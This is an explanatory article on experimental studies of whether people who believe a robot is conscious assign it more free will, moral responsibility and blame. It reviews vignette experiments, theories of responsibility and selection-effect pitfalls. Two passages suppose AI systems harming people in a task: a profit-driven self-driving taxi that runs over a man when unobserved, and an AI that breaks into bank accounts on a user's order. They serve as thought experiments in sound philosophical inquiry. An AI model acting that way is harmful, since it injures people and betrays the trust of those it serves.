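# Does believing a robot is conscious change how much free will and moral responsibility people assign it?

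## The question and the terms it uses

Experimental philosophers and psychologists study how ordinary people decide that someone acted freely or deserves blame, usually by giving them a short story and then a questionnaire. One story is set in a future where engineers have built humanoid machines that look, talk and act just like people and can be told apart only by looking inside them, for instance with an x-ray. Sal, one of these machines, is in a coffee shop when a man at a nearby table leaves without his wallet, and Sal steals it. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, told some participants that the machines are conscious and others that they are not, although the machines behave in exactly the same way in both versions. The question is whether people who read that Sal is conscious blame Sal more and are more willing to say that Sal acted freely.

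This question is about people's judgments. Surveys cannot settle whether any machine is conscious or could deserve blame. Shepherd likewise notes that common opinion does not decide which philosophical theory of free will is true, though philosophers who appeal to widely shared intuitions ought to know what those intuitions are. People's judgments also matter in practice because, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) point out in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, how a society holds anyone responsible depends on how its members perceive the agents involved.

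### What people read and what they believe

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall start from almost the same wallet case in their 2020 book chapter, *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* They expect most readers who believe the robots are conscious to see them as freer and more responsible. That claim is about belief, whereas Shepherd's experiment varied a text. The two are easy to confuse, but participants arrive with their own opinions, so a text may not determine what they believe.

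The text contains a *stated consciousness claim*, a sentence in the study materials telling participants whether the machine is conscious. Participants may not believe it. Shepherd found this in another experiment in the same paper, about a man called Jim. A neurological defect leaves Jim with no conscious awareness of anything on his right, and he punches a man who is standing there. Of the 99 people who read this version, 40 said, when asked, that Jim was aware he was punching the man.

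Those 40 also rated Jim's free will higher, at an average of 4.68 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.85 among the other 59. This comparison is a case of *grouping by answer*, which means comparing participants according to their own reply to a question. It does not establish that believing in Jim's awareness raised the rating, because people who insist that Jim knew what he was doing may have been readier to hold him responsible from the start. A *selection effect* is a difference that comes from who ended up in each group, not from what the study did to them.

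Participants also have beliefs about robots before a study begins. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that most people think of robots as neither free nor conscious, and that reading a few sentences does little to change this. Opinion about existing systems is more divided. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed nationally representative samples of US adults. About 20% thought that at least some existing AI was sentient (able to have good and bad experiences), and in the 2023 wave 10% thought ChatGPT was. Telling participants that a robot is conscious therefore contradicts what some of them believe and matches what others already believe.

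Prior beliefs also depend on when participants were asked. Shepherd's participants and those of Nahmias and colleagues answered before people used chatbots every day. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew had never asked that question before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Still, a participant today probably doesn't imagine a humanoid in a coffee shop on hearing the term.

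### Free will, responsibility, blame and cause

Researchers measure each of these ideas by asking participants to rate statements. The first three sample items below come from Shepherd's wallet study, which used a 1-to-6 agreement scale. The fourth comes from Lima and colleagues' study of human and AI advisers in bail decisions.

| Measure | What it is about | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Whether the agent chose the act and had control over it | "When Sal stole the wallet, he acted of his own free will." |
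| Moral responsibility | Whether the agent is a fit target of praise, blame, reward or punishment for what it does | "Sal is morally responsible for stealing the wallet." |
| Blame | Whether the agent deserves reproach for this particular act | "Sal deserves to be blamed for stealing the wallet." |
| Causal responsibility | Whether the agent's action or decision brought the outcome about | "The (agent)'s decision led to the prevention of the re-offense." |

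Studies use different questions to measure free will and moral responsibility. Shepherd used one statement for each. Nahmias and colleagues used seven-point ratings and combined eight statements into a free will scale (the robots can make choices, could do otherwise, and so on) and five into a moral responsibility scale, which also covers blame, punishment and reward. One of those five compares the robots' blame with that of their programmers. A participant who thinks the robots are blameworthy, but their programmers more so, could give that statement a low rating.

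The distinction between cause and blame is sharper. Lima and colleagues note that people can say an agent caused something without judging it morally. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about the two separately, on scales from 0 to 100. In one story, a user orders an AI system to make money by breaking into bank accounts, and it does. Participants gave the AI an average of 62.2 for causing the losses and 47.4 for blame. They gave the user 82 for cause and 86.7 for blame. If a survey asked only how "responsible" the AI was, participants could answer with either judgment in mind.

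### Two senses of "conscious", two sides of a perceived mind

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "conscious". *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. *Access consciousness* means that information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. If a car door slams on a robot's hand, and the robot registers the damage, mentions it and works out how to avoid doors in future, it is conscious of the damage in the access sense. It would also be phenomenally conscious if it felt pain.

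A study's wording of the consciousness claim determines which of these it tests, and the wording in the wallet experiment covers more than one. Its conscious machines feel pain, experience emotions and see colours, which is phenomenal consciousness, but they also consciously deliberate about what to do. Deliberation is close to the choosing that a free will item is about. Nahmias and colleagues left deliberation out and described only pain, colours and emotions.

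How people without philosophical training divide up the mind is an empirical matter, and the standard starting point is Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. In each, a respondent compared 13 characters in pairs, among them a baby, a dog, a frog, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys concerned a single mental capacity, such as which of the two is better able to feel pain. The authors then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next. The 18 capacities fell into two groups:

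- *Perceived experience* is how far people think an entity can feel. It covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- *Perceived agency* is how far people think an entity can plan, decide and control itself. It covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

A character can rate high on one and low on the other. Respondents, for example, gave God much agency and little experience. The difference matters for blame. When the survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. These correlations are across 13 very different characters, so they do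 not show that making one robot seem more capable of feeling would leave its blame unchanged. But they are a reason to ask whether telling people a robot is conscious changes how much agency they see in it, how much experience, or both.

A participant who reads only that a robot is conscious may imagine that it suffers, or that it knows what it is doing. "Consciousness" belongs to the experience list, but only narrowly. Its factor loadings in Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), which express how closely a capacity goes with each dimension, are .71 for experience and .69 for agency. The survey explained the term broadly, as the capacity for "having experiences and being aware of things".

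People rate current AI systems low on agency and even lower on experience. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate 14 real systems from 0 to 100. The agency items covered abilities such as making plans and working towards goals, and the experience items covered pain and pleasure. The systems' average ratings ranged from about 22 to 39 for agency and from about 5 to 17 for experience.

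Researchers who study free will pay special attention to *reactive emotions*, which are guilt, shame, pride, regret, indignation and similar feelings tied to how people treat one another. Nahmias and colleagues call them Strawsonian emotions, after the philosopher Peter Strawson, who grounded responsibility in such attitudes.

### How the experiments work

A *vignette* is a short written scenario that participants read before answering questions. In a vignette experiment, researchers write two or more versions that differ in one respect and compare the answers. For example, in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) wrote two matched sets of seven statements about an invented office assistant called Corion. One set describes Corion as having moods, emotions and senses, and the other describes it as having none. All participants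 then read the same account of Corion's working day, in which the boss blames Corion for a mistake.

Each person read one of two sets, chosen by *random assignment*. People who already think AI can feel, people who blame easily and people who have watched a lot of science fiction are about equally likely to land in either group, so the groups differ only by chance before they read the text. If their answers then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the text caused the difference. Researchers usually report this as a p-value, which is how often a gap at least this large would turn up if the text had no effect. By convention, a value below .05 counts as significant. A larger value does not show that the effect is zero, since a small study can easily miss a small effect.

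Random assignment also cannot show which belief caused the effect. The statements about Corion described only sensing and feeling, but they made participants think it was more autonomous as well. Researchers often try to address this with a *mediation analysis*, a statistical estimate of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. But the experiment randomly assigns only the text, so this estimate depends on assumptions that the experiment does not guarantee.

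A *manipulation check* is a question that tests whether participants took in or accepted what the vignette told them. The question about Jim's awareness was one, and it exposed a problem. For Corion, the check consisted of six questions about whether it could feel pain, perceive with its senses and so on, with the answers averaged on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who read that Corion was sentient gave it an average of 69.37, and the others gave it 6.45. Most readers evidently accepted the description. But the average was well below 100 and individual answers varied widely, so the same description convinced some readers far more than others.

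*Cohen's d*, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The two averages above differ by 62.92. The standard deviations, which measure spread, were 26.18 among those who read that Corion was sentient and 15.84 among the rest. Averaging their squares and taking the square root gives a combined spread of about 21.6, so d = 62.92 / 21.6, or 2.91. Because d is in units of spread, it allows comparisons between studies that used six-point, seven-point and hundred-point scales.

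Ladak and colleagues follow the convention that a d of .5 is a medium effect and .8 a large one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of .5 means that about 69% of the higher group score above the other group's average, where 50% would mean no difference. A d of 2.91 is very large, but it measures how far people accepted a description, not whether they would blame Corion.

### The short answer

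People who judge a robot to be conscious attribute more free will and moral responsibility to it than people who judge that it is not. When participants are randomly assigned to read that the robot is conscious, they also rate its free will higher, by a lot in Shepherd's experiment and slightly in Nahmias and colleagues' experiment. Shepherd found that moral responsibility ratings rose too, but Nahmias and colleagues detected no change. Telling people that a machine is conscious therefore changes how responsible they hold it less reliably than the difference between believers and doubters would suggest.

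## Why consciousness might raise, lower or not affect responsibility

Sal behaves identically in both versions of the wallet story, so anyone who expects participants to judge the versions differently has to explain what consciousness adds to an agent that already talks, plans and notices things. Theories of responsibility disagree about this. Most of them are about what responsibility actually requires, so they predict survey answers only if ordinary people think in roughly the same way. Psychologists proposed moral typecasting, by contrast, as a claim about how people judge.

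### Feeling and caring

Nahmias and colleagues considered several possible links between consciousness and free will before proposing their own. One is that a free agent must experience its options as open. But if that experience helps to cause behaviour, it is unclear what a robot lacks if it behaves the same way without the experience. If the experience causes nothing, it is even less clear how it could make an agent free.

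They argue instead that a free agent has to care about what happens. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is free only if things can matter to it.
2. Things can matter only to an agent that can feel how its choices turn out, with disappointment or suffering when they go against what it cares about and joy when they go well. It plausibly also has to foresee such feelings while it is choosing.
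3. Having such feelings requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. So an agent without phenomenal consciousness is not free, however well it reasons.

The argument builds on three philosophers. Peter Strawson held that people are responsible when they are appropriate targets of reactive emotions, which respond to the good or ill will people show one another. Harry Frankfurt held that a free agent guides its conduct by what it really cares about. Chandra Sripada added that caring involves a pattern of emotions. Someone who cares about children in Sudan, for example, is prone to sadness and despair when things go badly for them. Sripada did not say explicitly that these emotions must be felt, but Nahmias and colleagues do.

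If people think this way, those who accept that Sal has feelings should rate Sal's free will higher. They should also blame Sal more, since resentment and guilt are as much about blame as about freedom. Emotions should matter more than sensations, so a robot that saw colours but had no emotions should be rated only slightly higher. Nahmias and colleagues found that ratings of emotion statistically accounted for the effect on free will. They also accept that reasoning and self-reflection are crucial, so the increase should appear for machines that people already regard as competent reasoners.

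The most serious objection is that a machine might care without feeling anything. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. In a dark, narrow lane, Tesber detects a man lying on the ground. Stopping would take time, the passengers are not looking and nobody will find out, so Tesber runs him over. We would call a human driver ruthless for doing this.

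To show that the same goes for Tesber, they adopt Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that to care about something is to desire it for its own sake. Machines could have such desires on several leading theories of desire. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it about. On another, a desire is a feature of a reward-based learning system, and some software already learns from rewards. Only the theory that defines desire by feelings is an obstacle, and they think even that theory leaves the question open, because nobody knows which physical systems can feel. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people. Its designers could easily have given it one, and then it would have stopped. The missing desire therefore explains the killing, and Tesber acted without good will.

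A defender of the caring account can reply that this argument establishes only a thin kind of blame. Altehenger and colleagues argue that it is fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did. Their kind of blame involves no resentment or indignation, and they do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment. They also set Sripada's view aside, partly because they do not want to assume that machines have emotions. The two sides disagree about whether desire without feeling amounts to caring. A participant could, without contradiction, call the nonconscious Sal ruthless and still see no sense in punishing it.

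### Knowing what one is doing

Neil Levy ties responsibility to access consciousness instead. His *consciousness thesis* is that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. An example from Woodward's *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action* illustrates the idea. A sleepwalker takes cake from the refrigerator, breaking a promise to keep to the family diet. The sleepwalker finds the cake, but the fact that eating it breaks a promise has no effect on what the sleepwalker does.

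Levy's argument, as Woodward reconstructs it, relies on the theory that consciousness makes information available throughout the mind, in what psychologists call a global workspace. An act that comes from a state outside the workspace responds to only some of what the agent believes and values, so it is a poor expression of who the agent is.

The prediction of Levy's thesis for Sal depends on how the study describes the machines. Participants in both groups read that Sal noticed the wallet, and a machine that talks and acts just like a human could presumably report whose wallet it was. Sal therefore seems to have access to the relevant facts whether conscious or not. Nahmias and colleagues' text leaves out deliberation, so on Levy's view, describing Sal as conscious should not change how responsible participants think Sal is. But Shepherd's nonconscious machines do not consciously deliberate.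 Some participants may infer that the nonconscious Sal acts like a sleepwalker, and they should blame the conscious Sal more. The thesis is about moral responsibility, so its implications for free will ratings are less direct.

Habits are an obvious difficulty for Levy's view. Woodward points out that most drivers signal a turn without being aware of it, yet they do it for a reason and we hold them responsible if they forget. Levy could answer that the relevant facts only have to be available to consciousness, though Woodward is unsure whether Levy means this weaker version. Matt King and Peter Carruthers raise a deeper objection. They argue that the workspace contains mental images and inner speech but never beliefs or intentions, which would mean that the intentions behind our actions are never conscious. Information might also be integrated without consciousness. Levy has argued against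 several supposed examples, but the question isn't settled. Participants can think that someone who doesn't know what he is doing is less to blame without having a view on any of these disputes.

### Reasons and values without feeling

*Reasons-responsive theories* hold that responsibility depends on how an agent handles reasons. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, an agent is responsible for an act only if the process that produced it recognises reasons and reacts to them flexibly enough. If Sal would have left the wallet alone on learning that the man needed the money for medicine, then Sal's conduct responds to at least some moral reasons. Since both versions of Sal behave identically, both should respond to the same reasons, and telling people that Sal is conscious should not change how much free will or blame they assign. Shepherd quotes the philosopher Gideon Yaffe's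 remark that "there is no reason to suppose that consciousness is required for reasons-responsiveness".

One objection is that a conscious and a nonconscious machine may behave identically but differ in whether they have reasons at all. Declan Smithies argues that a mental state plays a rational role only if it is conscious or its content could become conscious. On that view, a nonconscious Sal only behaves as if it were weighing reasons. Shepherd suggests that reasons-responsive theorists could adopt this position, and their theory would then predict that people assign more responsibility to a robot they believe is conscious. The usual reply is that we can explain what weighing reasons does without mentioning how it feels. Daniel Dennett, whom Nahmias and colleagues quote, held that nonconscious creatures could evaluate themselves rationally and react appropriately to reasons, and he suggested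 that freedom depends on just these abilities.

*Deep-self theories* hold that an act is free when it comes from the desires or values that make up the agent's real self. In Frankfurt's early version, these are the desires the agent wants to act on. A machine might represent and rank its own desires this way without feeling anything. If so, the sentence about consciousness should again make no difference. Sripada's version adds emotion, which is why Nahmias and colleagues could build on it.

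Some related theories allow responsibility for things that people never consciously chose. On these theories, a friend who forgets to help you move can be responsible for forgetting, because it reveals that he doesn't care enough. This doesn't imply that a creature that is never conscious could be responsible. George Sher argues that people are responsible for more than they are aware of, but still thinks that beings without conscious thought would not be responsible at all.

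Shepherd compared the deep self with awareness in the experiment about Jim's blind side. Some participants read that Jim is a brawler with "KILL" tattooed on his fist, and others that he is a pacifist who teaches conflict resolution. The 166 participants gave these average free will ratings on the six-point scale:

| | Punch fits Jim's character | Punch is out of character |
|---|---|---|
| Jim is aware of the man he punches | 5.64 | 5.06 |
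| Jim is not aware of him | 4.17 | 4.21 |

Awareness had a large effect, while fit with character had no significant effect. This suggests that people give the deep self less weight than it has in these theories. The result doesn't refute the theories, and the ratings for the unaware Jim were still above the middle of the scale, as many deep-self theorists would expect.

A more general argument against requiring consciousness comes from Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Engineers set out to build a robot that is a moral agent, and the one thing they cannot give it is phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could still have the four key capacities:

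- **Intentional action** takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not feel like anything. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without any accompanying experience.
- **Moral concepts** such as pain have a third-person side, which we use when someone else is hurt. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons** means noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an action, and deciding accordingly.
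- **Moral understanding** means being able to explain why something is wrong and to apply the explanation to new cases.

Access consciousness is necessary for all this, in Semler's view, so the argument is compatible with Levy's.

Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, even if it has not felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that we often understand wrongs we have not experienced and cannot imagine. For instance, we know that it is bad for an octopus to suffer, without any idea of what its suffering is like. The reply is incomplete, because everyone who understands the wrong in these examples has felt something. Semler admits this and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Semler also accepts that the reply will not convince philosophers who base responsibility on emotion, so it does little to weaken the caring account.

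People might also see no difference between the two versions of Sal because engineers built both. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots cannot be responsible because other agents designed their goals and values, as a manipulator might implant goals in a person. Anyone who thinks this way should give both versions low ratings. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless man is ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so. That is plausible for judgments of character, but it doesn't settle whether punishing him would be fair.

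### Suffering and moral typecasting

*Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) gives a reason to expect people to blame a conscious machine less. Gray and Wegner distinguish moral agents, who can do right or wrong, from moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. They hypothesize that the more people see someone as one of these, the less they see that person as the other.

The idea starts from roles in a single event. A theft has a thief and a victim, and normally nobody is both. But the hypothesis also covers capacities, because Gray and Wegner expect people to put less blame on someone who merely seems sensitive to harm, and expect this effect to carry over into later events. The hypothesis can therefore apply to Sal, who is not a victim in the story.

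The most relevant experiment had 78 participants. In its scenario, Michael is genetically sensitive to pain, Jeffrey is genetically less sensitive, and the two steal a car together. Participants rated who should be held more responsible, from 1 (definitely Michael) through 4 (can't decide) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 4.41, a small but statistically significant lean towards blaming the man who feels less pain. In a separate experiment about lasting roles, Jeffrey gets Michael fired by hiding cocaine in his desk, and later each of them short-changes a waitress. Participants blamed Michael slightly less for the short-changing, with an average about a quarter of a point from the midpoint.

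A critic could attribute this to weakness. Someone who feels pain easily may seem feeble, and people may assume that a feeble man didn't lead the car theft. Gray and Wegner tested a similar worry. Participants thought that Jeffrey would feel less pain than Michael from a fall when Jeffrey had led Michael out of a restaurant without paying, but not when he had merely taken the lead in booking flights. So the trade-off seems to involve moral agency specifically. But this experiment varied agency and measured perceived pain, whereas the prediction about Sal concerns the effect of perceived pain on blame, which weakness could still explain. The result also makes the prediction for free will uncertain, since a free will item is partly about general control over one's actions.

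Other researchers have challenged typecasting theory more broadly. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) disputes its premise that morality always involves one party doing something to another. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people attributed less agency to those who had done harm, whereas typecasting seems to predict that they would attribute more. Some of this is compatible with the theory, because agency in the sense of rationality and self-control is not the same as blameworthiness.

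FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online record of repeat studies, reports that Klein and colleagues (2018) replicated the finding that people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult (d = 0.95). This does little to distinguish the theories in this section, because babies can hardly reason and so every theory predicts the result.

Even if typecasting is real, it may not lower blame for a robot. In the 2007 mind survey, agency and experience came out as separate dimensions, which seems to conflict with a trade-off between them. Gray and Wegner answer that the same data also fit two different axes: how much mind an entity has overall, and how far that mind leans towards acting or towards feeling. Michael and Jeffrey both have full human minds, so making Michael more sensitive shifts him only along the second axis. People who read that a robot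 is conscious could instead move it up the first axis, from little mind to a lot, and might then attribute both more feeling and more responsibility to it.

The effect would also be hard to detect, because each participant in the robot experiments reads about only one kind of robot. Gray and Wegner usually asked participants to compare two people directly, since some effects had been less visible in pretests without a comparison.

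### What happens to the makers

Typecasting implies that engineers should look more blameworthy when the machine they built can suffer. Gray and Wegner argue that people see someone as more of an agent when that person is paired with a vulnerable figure. In the scenario for one of their experiments, train passengers overthrow a group of terrorists. Participants held a schoolteacher more responsible for the revolt when his travelling companion was an orphan than when it was a Red Cross pilot (2.46 against 2.07 on a four-point scale).

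The other accounts don't directly cover the makers' responsibility. If people divide a fixed amount of blame, raising the machine's share lowers the makers'. But people may not divide blame this way. In the bank-account story described earlier, the average blame ratings for the AI and its user totaled 134, on scales that each ended at 100.

The table shows how ratings should change when people read that a machine is conscious instead of nonconscious, with its behaviour held fixed.

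| Account | Free will | Blame of the machine | Blame of its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring account (Nahmias and colleagues) | Rises | Rises | Falls if people divide a fixed amount of blame |
| Levy's consciousness thesis | No direct prediction | Rises if the machine seems more aware of what it is doing; otherwise no change | Falls if the machine's blame rises and people divide a fixed amount |
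| Reasons-responsive theories, and deep-self theories that do not require feeling | No change | No change | No change |
| Moral agency without consciousness (Semler), if people reason this way | No change | No change | No change |
| Moral typecasting (Gray and Wegner) | Unclear | Falls, unless the machine also seems to have more of a mind overall | Rises |

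## Comparing people who say a robot is conscious with people who say it is not

An easy way to test these predictions is to describe a robot, ask readers whether it is conscious, and see whether those who say yes also think it is freer and more responsible. Nahmias and colleagues did this in the first of their two studies and found a large gap between the two groups. But a selection effect could produce this gap even if believing the robot is conscious had no effect on how free or responsible people think it is.

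### Robots and humans that behave alike

The participants were undergraduates at Georgia State University, with an average age just under 20, who answered in 2020 or earlier. The researchers dropped 49 of the 373 for giving incomplete answers, failing attention checks or rushing, which left 324.

Each participant read one of three descriptions, chosen at random. Two described humanoid robots like Sal. In one, the robots learn from experience and can pick up a new language by talking to its speakers. In the other, their makers have programmed in everything they need, including every language. The third described ordinary humans.

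All three ended with the same scenes. Taylor yells and guards a hand after a car door slams on it. Sam spills water on someone and apologises profusely. Kelly frees a whining dog's paw from a sewer grate, Frances shivers on a snowy walk and puts on gloves, and Ryan stands in a shop aisle for a minute choosing between two cereals. The text never mentions whether the robots are conscious. Nobody does anything seriously wrong, so participants rated how responsible such robots would be if they did. The participants who read about Sal judged a particular theft instead.

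Participants rated 47 statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into seven scales. The free will scale had eight statements: that the robots have free will, can make choices, could do otherwise, control their actions, and act of their own free will when they do good and when they do wrong; that the robots, rather than their programmers, are in control; and that what the robots do is up to them. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale and has a maximum of 1, was .84 for free will and .73 for the five responsibility statements. The responsibility scale is therefore a little noisier, which tends to make differences look slightly smaller.

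The robots scored lower than the humans on all seven scales. Assuming 211 people read about robots and 113 about humans, the differences are about d = 1.5 for free will and d = 1.2 for responsibility. People were randomly assigned to read about robots or humans, so the descriptions caused these differences. But consciousness is only one possible reason, because readers may also think that a machine designed by engineers cannot be free.

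Whether the robots learned or came preprogrammed made no detectable difference on any scale, which surprised the researchers. Readers may have found the information unimportant, or may have kept thinking of robots as fully programmed despite the text.

### The gap between yes and no

Participants also answered yes or no when asked whether the robots have conscious experiences. Among the 211 people who read about robots, the table compares those who said yes with those who said no. It also shows the comparison between robots and humans. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which is how much that difference would typically vary by chance between samples. The number in brackets after t is the number of participants minus two.

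| Scale | Humans above robots, t(322) | "Yes" above "no", t(209) | Smallest possible d for "yes" above "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | 12.62 | 5.97 | 0.82 |
| Moral responsibility | 10.72 | 4.72 | 0.65 |
| Basic emotions | 20.00 | 7.09 | 0.98 |
| Reactive emotions | 17.21 | 8.57 | 1.18 |
| Conscious sensation | 14.73 | 7.11 | 0.98 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 14.94 | 7.70 | 1.06 |
| Understanding minds | 10.28 | 8.01 | 1.10 |

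The d values in the last column are calculated from the t values using the formula d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Nahmias and colleagues do not report how many people gave each answer, so the column assumes equal groups, which gives the smallest possible d for each t value with a total of 211 people. If only 50 people had said yes, for example, d would be 0.97 for free will and 0.76 for responsibility.

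The average ratings for robots were near the midpoint of the scale. The split shows that this is at least partly because some participants saw a good deal of mind in the robots and others saw much less, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that most participants were unsure.

In a footnote, Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge selection bias, warning that grouping people by their responses may misrepresent the population they meant to study. This understates the problem, because even in a representative sample, people who say a robot is conscious could differ from people who say it is not in ways that affect all their other answers.

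The table gives some reason to suspect this. People who said the robots were conscious gave higher ratings for everything, and the gap was larger for reasoning and reflection than for free will. Yet in the second study, which randomly assigned some people to read that the robots were conscious, the claim had no detectable effect on ratings of reasoning.

### How the gap could arise without an effect of belief

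People differ in how readily they attribute minds to machines. Those who do so easily will tend to say that a robot is conscious, and also that it chooses freely, feels guilt and deserves punishment. This tendency makes the answers correlate even if none of them causes another.

Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The researchers worded about a third of the statements negatively and reversed their scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a person's tendency to agree adds one point to every answer, two thirds of the statements raise the score and one third lower it, so the score still rises by a third of a point.

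The influence could also run from free will to consciousness. A reader may see Ryan hesitate over the cereal, conclude that he is making a choice, and infer that he must be conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Most thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. People who think this have a reason to infer that a machine has subjective experience when they see it do such things.

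Blame may influence judgments about the mind as well. In Shepherd's second experiment, Jim has no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes undoes what his right hand is doing. During a quarrel, the left hand punches a man. Participants who had read that Jim was violent blamed him more than those who had read that he was a pacifist (4.23 against 3.20 on a six-point scale). They also agreed more that he had decided to throw the punch (3.06 against 2.03). Shepherd thinks it is obviously false that Jim decided, and suggests that a wish to blame the violent Jim distorted the answers. Participants may also have simply found it more believable that a violent man would decide to punch someone.

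People may also want their answers to be consistent. The researchers put their comprehension checks after the ratings. If the yes/no question was one of these checks, participants answered it after rating whether the robots can suffer, feel shame and enjoy the softness of a blanket. Those who had agreed to much of this might have felt awkward denying that the robots have conscious experiences.

Finally, people who say a robot is conscious may not believe it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that can lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, from strategic pretence to delusion. Survey respondents might give the answer that seems expected, or show support for a community such as a chatbot's fan forum. Others might treat the statement as true only in imagination, as people do with cartoon characters, and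 some answer carelessly.

Nahmias and colleagues asked participants to answer from their own understanding, not according to how others might answer, which should discourage conformity. But they also asked participants to imagine the robots. Someone absorbed in the story may call the robots conscious, free and responsible within it without having a settled view about machines.

### An example in which belief has no effect

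In a hypothetical study, 200 people read about the same robot. Half are generous raters, who give any humanoid robot a 5 for free will, and half are sceptics, who give any humanoid robot a 3. Their beliefs about whether the robot is conscious would not affect these ratings. When a researcher asks whether it is conscious, 80 of the generous raters and 20 of the sceptics say yes.

| Answer | Generous raters (free will 5) | Sceptics (free will 3) | Average free will rating |
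|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 20 | (80 × 5 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 4.6 |
| No | 20 | 80 | (20 × 5 + 80 × 3) / 100 = 3.4 |

People who say the robot is conscious rate its free will 1.2 points higher than people who say it is not, even though the belief itself has no effect on the ratings. Generous raters give a 5 and sceptics give a 3, whether or not they say the robot is conscious. The gap arises because generous raters make up a larger share of those who say it is.

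Real ratings would vary within each type. With a standard deviation of 1, the gap gives a d of about 0.94 and a t of about 6.6, both close to what Nahmias and colleagues found for free will. Ordinary differences between people could therefore produce a gap of that size, although this does not establish that their participants fell into two such types. The tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out this one.

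Now suppose that researchers choose at random who reads that the robot is conscious. Each group will contain about 50 generous raters and 50 sceptics, so both will average about 4 and the gap will disappear.

Selection can also hide an effect. If the people most inclined to call machines conscious were also the most inclined to blame engineers for what machines do, those who say a robot is conscious could blame it about as much as those who say it is not, even if believing it was conscious made each person blame it more.

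### Splitting or trimming a randomised study

Random assignment protects a comparison from bias only if researchers compare the groups as assigned. Shepherd's first experiment, about Jim's blind side, shows what happens when they don't. Jim is not aware of what is on his right, but his brain still processes it. When neurologists show him an X or a Y there, he names it correctly but insists he is guessing. Before the punch, Jim has lost $100 to Larry at darts, and Larry has crept up beside him and sneered. Shepherd randomly assigned participants to read that Larry was on Jim's left, where Jim was aware of him, or on his right.

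The 40 readers who thought Jim was aware of the punch, contrary to the text, rated his free will higher than the other 59 (4.68 against 3.85, d ≈ 0.65). All 99 had read the same text, so the text cannot explain the difference.

Participants who thought Jim was aware gave an average rating of 4.45 when asked whether he decided to punch Larry, compared with 3.00 among the others (a d of about 1.1). They may have seen an angry man punch the person he was angry with, concluded that he had decided to do it, and then inferred that he was aware. Or they may have first assumed he was aware and judged the decision accordingly. The answers fit either order. However, people who concluded that Jim had decided did not always infer that he was aware, since 21 of the 59 who denied his awareness still agreed that he had decided.

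Participants who read that Jim was aware of Larry rated his free will at roughly 5.35 on average. The full comparison group of 99 averaged 4.19, so the difference between the randomised groups is about 1.16 points. Dropping the 40 who did not take the story as intended would lower the comparison group's average to 3.85 and increase the difference to 1.50.

The larger figure compares different kinds of people, so it isolates the effect of awareness less well than it appears to. It leaves out the 40, who tend to see awareness and freedom even when told there is no awareness. Similar people must have read the other version, but they could not be identified and removed because that version did describe awareness. Shepherd kept all 99 participants in the main analysis and wrote a new story, about the uncontrolled hand, to make the absence of conscious control clearer.

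Removing the people who did not accept what they read from both groups does not solve the problem. In the example of 200 imaginary participants, suppose chance puts 50 generous raters and 50 sceptics in each group. Among those who read that the robot is conscious, all the generous raters accept it but only 20 of the sceptics do. Among those who read that it is not conscious, all the sceptics accept it but only 20 of the generous raters do. If the researcher keeps only the people who accepted what they read, the average free will rating is 4.43 in the first group and 3.57 in the second, a difference of 0.86, even though the text changed nobody's rating.

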